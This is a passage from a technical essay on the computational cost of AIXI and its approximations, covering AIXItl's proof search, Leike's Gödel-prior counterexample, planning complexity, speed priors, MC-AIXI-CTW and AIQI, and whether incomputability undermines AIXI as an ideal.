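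A stricter condition would solve this. Each proof would also have to show that a program's claim never exceeds its expected next reward plus its own expected next claim, including the effect of the time limit. Program p would fail this condition because it first claims 0.9, then receives a reward of 0 and claims 0. If every candidate meets the condition, so does AIXItl, since switching programs can only replace the next claim with a higher one. Applying the inequality at each step shows that AIXItl's value is at least as high as the claim it adopts. With an infinite horizon, the argument also uses discounting to make claims far in the future negligible. Hutter's theorem does not include this condition, so it guarantees a high claim but not a high value.

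### What does it cost?

According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXItl needs, up to constant factors,

- n² · 2ⁿ steps to search through the proofs at the start, and
- 2ˡ · t steps per cycle after that.

With l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each runs for a billion steps, a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. 100 bits is enough for about 12 characters of plain text, so few useful programs are that short. Doubling l to 200 squares the number of programs.

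The search for proofs takes even more computation. A proof of VA(p) must contain a description of p, so n must be larger than l, and is typically much larger. For n = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check, and each check takes about a million steps. AIXItl could then act for about 10²⁶⁸ cycles before its cycles had taken as much computation as the preparation. Hutter admits that this limits the practical significance of the time bound per cycle.

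RSA encryption illustrates the difference between AIXI and AIXItl. An RSA public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt messages quickly. Exact AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt them, because a short program can find the primes by trying all possibilities, and AIXI has no limit on computation. AIXItl could in theory find the primes during its preparation, but Hutter notes that no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

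### A machine that leaves AIXItl with no programs

The proof requirement can also prevent AIXItl from finding any valid programs. Leike constructs a reference machine on which this happens however large l, t and n are. The resulting prior is called the Gödel prior, after Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent formal system like PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, q never halts, but PA cannot prove this. Now let U be the usual reference machine. A new machine, U′, runs a program p at cycle k as follows:

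1. It runs q for k steps.
2. If q has halted, it outputs a claim of 2.
3. Otherwise, it does what U would do.

Since q never halts, U′ always does the same as U. PA can prove this for any particular cycle by following q for the necessary number of steps, but it cannot prove it for all cycles at once.

Suppose that PA could prove VA(p) for some program p. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

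1. PA can prove that no value exceeds 1.
2. PA can therefore prove that if q halts, p will at some point make a claim of 2, which is too high, so VA(p) is false.
3. This is equivalent to saying that if VA(p) is true, q never halts.
4. From the proof of VA(p), PA could then conclude that q never halts, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot.

So PA cannot prove VA(p) for any program, and AIXItl has no program to follow. The proof is impossible even for a program that always claims 0, because PA cannot rule out that U′ will eventually replace that claim with 2.

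A stronger formal system solves the problem for this machine. Standard set theory, for example, proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove that U′ and U are equivalent. But one can build another machine around the consistency of set theory. Leike notes that the argument works for every formal system that cannot prove its own consistency.

The argument also depends on U′ running the candidate programs. If AIXItl ran them on the ordinary machine U and used U′ only to define ξ, the failure would be avoided, because PA could verify the program that always claims 0 as well as more useful programs. At cycle k, a more useful program could run q for k + m steps, check that q has not halted, and then base its claim on the rewards of the next m steps, for which the two machines agree.

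### Does AIXItl converge to AIXI?

Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and denies that it converges to AIXI. In 2007, Hutter wrote only that he expected convergence "in some sense" as l, t and n grow. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) gave a convergence theorem in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* links this theorem to the conditions that the value is lower semicomputable and that the proof system is strong enough. For the second, it cites Leike's discussion of the Gödel prior.

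We can show directly why both conditions matter. Let h be any history and let ε > 0. As in the claims, we measure values without dividing by the probability of h.

1. Choose a plan for the next m steps whose expected reward in those steps is within ε/2 of the optimal value. Discounting ensures that there is one.
2. Since the value is lower semicomputable, a finite computation can confirm a lower bound within another ε/2 of the plan's value.
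3. Let p be a program that stores the plan in a table. After h, it claims this lower bound. After every other history, it claims 0.
4. The formal system can prove VA(p). The finite computation provides the proof for h, and the other claims are valid because rewards are never negative.
5. Once l, t and n are large enough, p is among the candidates, so the highest claim after h is within ε of the optimal value. Whichever program makes that claim has a value at least as high, so its action is at most ε worse than the best one.

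Because there are finitely many actions, only optimal ones meet this standard when ε is small enough. As the three parameters grow, AIXItl's action after h eventually becomes optimal and stays optimal, although it may keep switching between actions of equal value. Its value at the start also converges to AIXI's, for the same reason that the stopped approximation's does.

The argument assumes that the formal system proves only true statements and can prove what simple programs output. The Gödel prior violates the second assumption, so step 4 fails. The convergence result and Leike's counterexample are compatible because AIXItl converges on an ordinary reference machine with a suitable proof system, but not on every machine with every proof system. Leike's statement that AIXItl does not converge is too strong if it refers to all machines.

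AIXItl is a computable policy for any fixed l, t and n, so it is not ε-optimal for any ε below 1. The same is true if the parameters grow with the agent's age according to a computable rule.

### Are the proofs worth the trouble?

The stopped approximation converges in the same sense, and it does so on every reference machine without using proofs. This supports Leike's view that AIXItl is more complicated than necessary if the aim is only to approximate AIXI.

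But proofs can save computation. An environment may have a short program that runs slowly and a longer one that produces the same percepts quickly. The short program has more weight in ξ, so it matters more for the value. A direct approximation has to run the short program, but a proof that the two are equivalent lets a candidate run the fast one and still count the weight of the short one. Hutter mentions the digits of π, which have both short, slow programs and long, fast ones.

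Leike suggests speeding up the stopped approximation with Hutter search, a general method that Hutter published in 2002. The method starts from a correct but slow program. It searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within a certain time, while running the program with the best proved time bound found so far. Its running time is at most about five times that of the fastest program with such a proof, plus terms that include the time needed to find the proof. This removes the factor 2ˡ from the running time, but the proof search adds a constant that can be enormous. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the method an elegant theoretical solution for removing the factor 2ˡ.

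Hutter search accepts a faster program only if it produces exactly the same output as the original, so here it would have to reproduce even the approximation's bad outputs. AIXItl accepts any program whose claims can be justified. A chess program that finds better moves by a different method could therefore be a candidate for AIXItl, but it could not replace the approximation in Hutter search.

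## How costly are universal agents with computable priors or models?

An agent whose beliefs are computable still needs computation to plan and to learn. Planning means comparing possible courses of action, and learning means working out how probable each percept is after a given history. The two amounts of computation multiply, because a planner needs new probabilities at every branch of its search.

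### The size of a full search

Unfolded over m steps, the Bellman equation is a tree that branches at every action and every percept. With A actions and E percepts, it has (A · E)^m branches. With 2 actions, 4 percepts and 20 steps, that is

8²⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that evaluated a billion branches per second would need 36 years for one decision. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) calls the growth in computation time unacceptable for all but tiny horizons.

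Growth in computing power extends an agent's lookahead only slowly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. At that rate, an agent that needs 8 times as much computation for each further step could look two steps further ahead every three years.

A full search needs much less memory than time. A program can follow one branch to its end, add the result to a running total and reuse the space for the next branch, so it stores only the current path and one partial result per step.

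Fixing the discount factor and tolerance also fixes the effective horizon. The number of branches is then constant, however complicated the environment is, but it can be enormous. The 44-step search for ε-optimal AIMU had about 3 × 10²⁶ branches. The classical results on the difficulty of planning apply when the horizon grows with the size of the problem.

### Visible and hidden states

Planning takes much less computation if the agent always sees the complete state of the environment and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a problem is called a fully observed Markov decision process. Many branches of the search tree then lead to the same state, so a program needs to evaluate each state only once per step. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives a figure of about |S|² · |A| operations per step, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.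 With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a 20-step plan takes about 80 million operations.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis classified these problems in 1987 in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. Fully observed planning is P-complete for finite horizons, discounted rewards and long-run average costs. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and its P-complete problems are the ones that parallel computers are least likely to speed up greatly. Planning is easy to parallelise if the environment is deterministic.

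If the agent sees only part of the state, planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The branch-by-branch search gives the upper bound if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses the same search to prove this bound for problems that also involve an observer's beliefs.

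A small game shows why hidden states make planning hard. It uses a logical formula with many clauses, all of which must be true.

1. The environment secretly picks one clause at random.
2. The agent and a fair coin take turns to set the formula's variables to true or false, and the agent sees each toss.
3. At the end, the agent receives reward 1 if the secret clause is true.

The agent can expect a reward of exactly 1 only if it can make every clause true whatever the coin does. Deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, in which "there exists" applies to the agent's choices and "for all" to the coin's. Such bounded quantifiers don't affect a problem's level in the arithmetical hierarchy, but the number of cases they cover determines the running time. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the environment needs about 80,000 states, since it tracks only the secret clause,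 the current step and whether the clause is already true. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to satisfy that one.

An agent that sees nothing has an easier problem. Its plan is just a list of actions, and *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) describes the finite-horizon problem as NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

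| What the agent sees | Horizon and reward | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The complete state | finite, discounted or average | P-complete |
| Nothing | finite | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | infinite, no discounting | undecidable |

The PSPACE result covers policies of any size, including ones with a separate entry for every history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, a class contained in PSPACE. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

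These results assume that the problem lists every state. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a short program with 100 yes-or-no variables can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. For such compact descriptions, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that no program can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the description.

Allowing the agent to be slightly suboptimal does not necessarily make the computation easier either. Suppose the agent itself sets all the variables of a logical formula whose clauses each have three parts, and receives reward 1 at the end if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, an agent that is ε-optimal for any ε below 1 must find a solution whenever one exists, so it would solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

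### Undecidable planning and computable AIMU

When the state is hidden and the horizon is infinite, no algorithm can determine the highest possible probability of ever reaching a goal, or even distinguish problems where this probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. ε-optimal AIMU is computable, even though its environment may also have hidden states.

The difference is discounting, which lets AIMU stop its search at the effective horizon. A search for the chance of ever reaching a goal has no such cutoff, because success after a billion steps counts as much as success after ten. If a program could calculate a sufficient horizon for every problem, it could decide each one by searching up to that horizon.

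*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* attributes the difficulty of long-run average rewards to the lack of a contraction property. Discounted rewards have this property, so errors in estimated values shrink at each step as the program works backwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of the next step causes an error of at most 0.09 in the present value.

Even with discounting, it is undecidable whether the optimal value exceeds a given threshold. As with ties between actions, no finite search can in general confirm that the value exactly equals the threshold, but an agent can act ε-optimally without confirming this.

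### Lower bounds after October 2026

Completeness compares the difficulty of problems but doesn't give their running times. For those, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis is true, the agent in the formula example also needs exponential time.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, as both the blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) and *From AGI to ASI* record. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables as roughly

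exp(n / √log n).

Planning lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. In practice, the exponent improves only modestly, since √log n is about 3 for n = 10,000.

The completeness results are unaffected, because their proofs translate every problem in a class into a planning problem, and the translations work no matter how fast the best algorithm is. A polynomial-time algorithm for planning with hidden states would still make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time, including every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

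### Priors that penalise running time

The universal mixture gives full weight even to programs that take extremely long to print a string. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, the speed prior, which gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict and what they cost. They also introduced a variant:

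S_Kt(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

As with M, the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, exactly as an extra bit does. Schmidhuber's own prior is, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σₚ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

so it penalises length twice as heavily. Compare a short, slow program with a long, fast one:

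| Prior | 10 bits, 2²⁰ steps | 20 bits, 2¹⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| S_Kt | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ |
| S_Fast | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |

To compute either speed prior, a program works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so short programs get more time. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. After that, the program needs to know how much the remaining computations could still add:

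- For S_Fast, the rest is at most 2^(−k). Twenty phases, or about 40 million steps, bring it below one millionth.
- For S_Kt, the bound is about 1/(k + 1), because long programs have a large total weight and may need only as many steps as they have bits. Bringing this bound below one millionth takes about a million phases and more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

The required precision depends on the string, because a string of n symbols may have a probability of only about 2^(−n) under S_Kt or 2^(−2n) under S_Fast. This leads to the following results:

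| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute, worst case | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Errors in the first n symbols of such a sequence | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss on random sources that are easy to compute | no useful bound known | order √(n log n) |

A source is "easy to compute" if a program can calculate its probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. The extra loss is the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows the source.

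### What speed priors give up

Penalizing running time reduces accuracy only slightly on sequences that can be computed quickly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n³ steps to print the first n symbols of a binary sequence. For n = 1 million, n³ is about 2⁶⁰, so S_Kt gives these symbols a probability of at least 2^(−1060). If the predictor always guesses the more probable symbol, then whenever it is wrong, the correct symbol had a probability of at most 1/2. Each error therefore at least halves the probability given to the sequence, so the predictor can make at most 1,060 errors, compared with at most 1,000 for M.

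If printing n symbols takes 2ⁿ steps, the same calculation gives a bound of 1,000 + n errors, which guarantees nothing because n predictions can contain at most n errors. M still learns such a sequence, with at most 1,000 errors.

S_Fast may also fail on random sources. A program that prints n fair coin tosses usually has to contain all n of them, so S_Fast assigns the result a probability of about 2^(−2n) instead of the true 2^(−n). The usual proof then gives a loss bound that grows in proportion to n. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast does not achieve S_Kt's bound on such sources, but they do not prove it.

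Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. The proof adds a time limit to Putnam's construction. If a fast program could compute either prior, another fast program could print a sequence that the prior predicts badly. This is a contradiction, because both priors make few errors on every sequence that a fast program can print.

An earlier method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, runs in polynomial time, but its user has to choose a time limit for the hypotheses in advance, and it has no guarantee for sources that need more time. S_Kt covers all polynomial time limits at once but requires far more computation.

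An agent that used S_Kt as its belief could choose ε-optimal actions by a finite search, because a program can compute S_Kt's probabilities to any precision. Like every computable policy, the agent would still receive no reward in the environment constructed against it. But that environment has to run the agent's enormous computation at every step, so S_Kt's guarantee for fast sources does not cover that environment. In a 20-step search, the agent would also need S_Kt's probabilities for each of 10¹⁸ branches.

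### Context trees and sampled futures

MC-AIXI-CTW, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011, was the first practical approximation of AIXI. It needs less computation because it replaces the universal mixture with a much narrower one and the full search with random sampling.

Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A tree might use one probability if the last bit was 1, another if the last two were 1 and 0, and a third if they were 0 and 0. To estimate each probability, the agent counts what followed that context. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is

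(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

After three ones and no zeros, this is 0.875.

The mixture covers every tree up to a maximum depth D and gives larger trees less weight, as AIXI's prior does with longer programs. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3, 677 of depth at most 4, and more than 2^(2⁹⁵) of depth at most 96. Context tree weighting (CTW) averages over all of them without listing any. At each node n above the maximum depth, it calculates

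P(n) = ½ · P_count(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1).

The first term covers the case where the tree ends at n, and uses only the counts there. The second covers the case where the tree splits further, into the contexts n0 and n1. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so an update takes time proportional to D. The agent keeps a separate tree for each bit of a percept.

For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already proved effective in programs for the game of Go. It imagines one possible future at a time, drawing the percepts from its own predictions. Where it has visited a point before, it chooses the action a with the highest

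V̂(ha)/(m · R) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

Here V̂ is the average reward found so far, m the remaining horizon, R the range of possible rewards, T the number of visits and C a constant. The first term favours actions with high average rewards, and the second favours rarely tried ones. Beyond the known part of the tree, the simulated agent acts at random up to the horizon. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to those of the full search.

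In one test, the agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid without seeing where it is and looks 12 steps ahead. With 4 actions and 2 percepts, the full search has 8¹², or about 69 billion, branches. Veness and colleagues found that 500 simulations were enough for near-optimal play. With a context tree of depth 96, those simulations need about 1.2 million node updates, and about as many again to undo them. The computation per decision does not grow with the number of steps the agent has taken.

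### How well did it play?

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, it has to open one of two doors after listening for a tiger, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it must also listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. These are the resources it needed for near-optimal play on eight of the problems:

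| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
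| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The times are for an eight-core workstation of that period. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, and the rock-paper-scissors opponent had a predictable habit. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average against the opponent's strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight tasks.

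A simpler planner, which sampled futures after each possible action but built no tree, did about as well as multi-step planning on most of the problems. The clear exception was Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner's average reward was −0.97, compared with 3.97 for multi-step planning.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent saw only nearby walls and signs of food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. The best possible score is unknown.

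### What the narrower agent no longer guarantees

The context trees can learn any environment whose percepts depend, by fixed rules, on a limited number of recent bits. In these environments, the average squared prediction error over n steps falls in proportion to (log n)/n. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward approaches the optimum, though they admit the argument is not completely rigorous.

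Outside this class, the agent can fail to learn even very simple patterns. One example is a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else. After position 2,401, the 96 bits before every 1 are all zeros, and so are the 96 bits before some of the 0s. A tree of depth 96 cannot distinguish these cases, whereas a predictor using Solomonoff's prior soon learns the rule. Veness and colleagues also considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

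The agent also loses some of AIXI's incentive to explore, because the benefit of new information may come long after a horizon of 4 or 12 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore takes random actions during learning, at a rate that falls over time. This is safe in the test problems, where every episode eventually restarts, but a random action could do permanent damage in an environment with traps.

### Predicting returns instead of percepts

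Kim and Lee avoid the search. Their agent, AIQI, is model-free, meaning that it predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action over the next H steps instead of predicting percepts. It rounds these totals to M levels and usually takes the action with the highest expected total, but acts at random with a small fixed probability. In the 4 × 4 grid, a decision requires 4 × 13 = 52 probabilities, whereas a full search has 69 billion branches.

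AIQI learns the total for a given step only H steps later. It therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each one handles every Nth step. This way, the result of a predictor's last prediction is available by the time it makes its next one.

Kim and Lee compared a version based on context trees, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. Given the same limited computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three. Part of its advantage comes from more experience, because it ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000. Kim and Lee also limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 200 simulations per decision, or 40 in the grid, and note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

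AIQI is provably strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, a standard that no deterministic policy can meet for small ε. The proof assumes that the true distribution of the agent's future rewards is among its hypotheses. A reflective oracle can satisfy this assumption, but the agent is then no longer computable. Context trees do not generally satisfy it, so the proof does not cover AIQI-CTW.

Because AIQI has no model of its environment, what it learns also depends on which policy generated its experience. Suppose each episode has three steps and gives a reward only at the end. The reward is 1 if the agent chose α all three times, 0 if it started with α but later chose something else, and 0.3 if it started with another action. Another policy has controlled the agent so far, and when that policy started with α, it completed the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with α is worth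 0.15 on average and that any other start is worth 0.3, so it avoids starting with α except when it explores. A planner with an accurate model would choose α three times and receive 1. Kim and Lee use an environment of this kind to prove that AIQI may fail to learn optimal behaviour from another policy's history.

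## Does incomputability count against AIXI as an ideal?

Nobody can build AIXI, but many useful ideals are impossible to build, such as the frictionless engine that engineers compare real engines with. Whether incomputability is a fault depends on what the ideal is for. An ideal meant as a design to work towards is of little use if no series of programs approaches it, but one meant as an upper limit on performance only has to be something no agent can exceed.

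### Must an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter want a design to work towards. They postulate that any ideal for a "perfect agent" must be limit computable, and give a practical reason. Δ⁰₂ is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach, and they think a model above it would be useless as a guide to research. The requirement sorts the agents and predictors of the earlier sections like this:

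| Agent or predictor | Limit computable? |
|---|---|
| Predictions of M and M_norm | on every reference machine |
| ε-optimal AIXI under V | on every reference machine |
| Exact AIXI under V | not on at least one machine |
| ε-optimal AIXI under W, for small ε | not on at least one machine |
| M̄ | on no machine |

The two versions of AIXI that fail do so for different reasons. Exact AIXI under V fails because of ties, and an approximation loses no value by choosing any of the tied actions. Under W, for any program meant to approximate the ε-optimal agent on the constructed machine, there are histories after which its guesses settle on, or keep returning to, an action that loses at least 1/5 of the maximum value.

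It therefore makes more sense to apply the requirement to values than to actions. For every ε, some limit-computable policy should achieve a value within ε of the ideal's. Exact AIXI under V then meets this requirement on every machine, while AIXI under W still fails on some. Leike and Hutter in effect adopt this standard when they offer an ε-optimal version in response to the failure of exact AIXI.

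An ideal can meet the requirement and still not be useful, since a program that approaches it may give no sign of when its guesses are good. Failing the requirement also does not show that an ideal is wrong, because if W were the correct account of what an agent should want, its incomputability would only make it hard to follow.

### The price of learning every computable pattern

Defenders of AIXI reply that a universal method has to be incomputable. The argument goes back to Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define by a formula how strongly past observations support a prediction. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), sets out two conditions that Putnam thought such a formula should meet:

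- If the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability of the next correct observation must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there.
- For any computable pattern, a program must be able to find a number of further observations that would raise this probability above 1/2.

No formula meets both requirements, because a program could wait until the formula predicts that a pattern will continue, break the pattern, and start again. The proof that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable uses a similar argument.

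Carnap replied that some patterns are not worth learning. Putnam's example was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He would consider only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. MC-AIXI-CTW is restricted in almost the same way, so it cannot learn a sequence with 1s at the square-numbered positions. A method that does not have to learn such patterns can be computable.

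Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they invent theories. Their method keeps a list of proposed hypotheses and uses the first one that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method will settle on it. But the list comes from outside the method, and no program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian mixture does equally well if someone supplies it with the right hypotheses. The limit therefore applies to scientists' methods as much as to Carnap's formulas.

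The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka concluded in 1965 that an optimal inductive strategy, if there is one, cannot be computable. Solomonoff maintains in *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) that the incomputability of algorithmic probability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". A forecaster with a deadline can use the best explanations found so far. But any computable rule for doing this lacks the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which was the reason for accepting incomputability.

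Putnam's argument also shows that a universal predictor's predictions cannot be computable or even lower semicomputable. The same argument rules out upper semicomputable predictions, because once a program has confirmed that the probability of a 0 is below 1/2, it can add a 0 to the sequence and wait for the next opportunity. M's predictions are limit computable, so Δ⁰₂ is the lowest level at which universal prediction is possible, and it is also the highest level that Leike and Hutter allow.

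The defence that universality requires incomputability is weaker for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor, because AIXI is incomputable and still does not learn to act well in every computable environment. The limit-computable version of BayesExp does so on average under suitable discounting. No computable deterministic agent can do this, so universality in this sense requires incomputability for deterministic agents too.

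### Can a weaker standard of computability escape Putnam?

A bolder defence presents Solomonoff's predictor as the best possible method, whatever the source of the data. Hans Reichenbach argued for induction in this way: we cannot know that it will succeed, but it will succeed if any method does. A mixture comes close to this. If it gives predictor i the weight w(i), then on every sequence, computable or not,

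loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/w(i)).

Because the mixture dominates each predictor in it, if predictor i has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total log loss is at most 100 bits more than predictor i's, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that is at most 0.0001 bits per symbol.

To be the best possible method, a mixture must match every possible method and also be possible itself. Whether such a mixture exists depends on what we count as a possible method:

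| Predictors that count as possible methods | Does one of them match all the others? |
|---|---|
| Those with computable predictions | no |
| Those whose predictions a program can approximate from below | no |
| Those with limit-computable predictions | no |
| Those derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures | yes, M does |

Sterkenburg gives a reason to doubt that the last row rescues Solomonoff's predictor, M. A prediction method has to supply conditional probabilities, and M's are only limit computable. Someone who accepts M as a possible method has no good reason to reject other limit-computable predictors. One of these perfectly predicts a sequence on which M does no better than guessing, so M's extra loss on that sequence grows without limit. The same problem arises at every higher level of the hierarchy.

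Defenders can drop the claim that M is the best possible method and say only that it learns every computable source. Sterkenburg asks why they would not then mix only the computable measures. These give no probability to the sequence ending, so neither does their mixture, and the assumption that a computable measure generates the data seems more natural.

This simpler mixture need not be any harder to approximate than M's predictions. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but a machine with a halting oracle can construct a suitable mixture:

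1. Treat the output of program i on each string as the probability that the next symbol is 1.
2. For each length in turn, ask the oracle whether program i outputs a valid fraction for every string of that length.
3. If it ever fails to do so, use fair coin tosses from that length onward.
4. Give the result a weight of 2^(−i), and add up the results for all i.

Every result is a computable measure. If program i never fails, the result follows it throughout. Otherwise, the result is a finite table followed by coin tosses. Every computable measure is on the list, up to a constant factor. The mixture is therefore limit computable, dominates every computable measure and has no gaps.

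The same construction works for environments. An agent that used the resulting mixture would have limit-computable ε-optimal policies, and V and W would agree because no environment ever ends. The trouble that gaps cause for AIXI therefore comes from the choice to keep the mixture itself lower semicomputable, not from universality. Hutter needs lower semicomputability for other purposes, such as the proofs in AIXItl.

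### Can a short formula lead to a practical design?

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" that practical methods for learning from data could approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard gives researchers much guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation. For example, the first hypothesis in the list could be a predictor that treats every sequence as coin tosses. An approximation that stops before the second hypothesis is then a truncated Solomonoff prior that never learns anything.

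The standard rules out some infinite series of designs, because a series that approaches M must eventually learn every computable pattern. But any finite number of designs could be the start of a series that approaches M. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to think about which assumptions suit their data.

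Another hope is that AIXI's short formula might lead to a computable design that is both short and very general. Legg investigates this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) for programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

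Legg proves that powerful predictors must be long. Any computable predictor p gets every bit wrong on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. A program for this sequence only has to run p and reverse its answers, so it is at most some constant c bits longer than p. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be at least about n − c bits long. If c were 50, a 1,000-bit predictor would get every bit wrong on some sequence of complexity 1,050 or less.

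Predictors of nearly this length exist. One contains the number h of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then copies bit k + 1 from the first of these whose output matches the data so far. Once k is large enough, these h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. Almost all of the predictor's length comes from h, which takes about n bits to write down. No program can calculate h for every n, so careful engineering cannot supply it.

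A second theorem shows that, for large n, a formal system that proves only true statements cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If it could, a program could search for such a proof and output the predictor. The program would need only about log₂ n bits to specify n, plus a constant, but the shortest description of the predictor has about n bits, which is a contradiction when n is large. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of the formal system and the reference machine. Both theorems extend to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards.

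These results rule out less than they seem to, because they depend on sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence that some program can print quickly enough to reach the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The construction also works with limits that grow much faster than 2ⁿ, such as 2^(2ⁿ).

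This covers any pattern that anyone could generate in practice, so a short formula can lead to a short program with a proven and very general guarantee. But the program is impractically slow. It needs about 4 trillion steps to predict the 21st bit and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ to predict the 101st.

Legg notes that the first theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes running time. Reversing a bit takes little computation, so generating the sequence that defeats a predictor takes little more than running the predictor itself. By this measure, a predictor that learns every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be about as complex itself. For practical designs, running time matters more than program length. AIXI's formula defines what to calculate, but a designer still has to find shortcuts and decide which patterns the system won't learn.

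### AIXI as an upper limit

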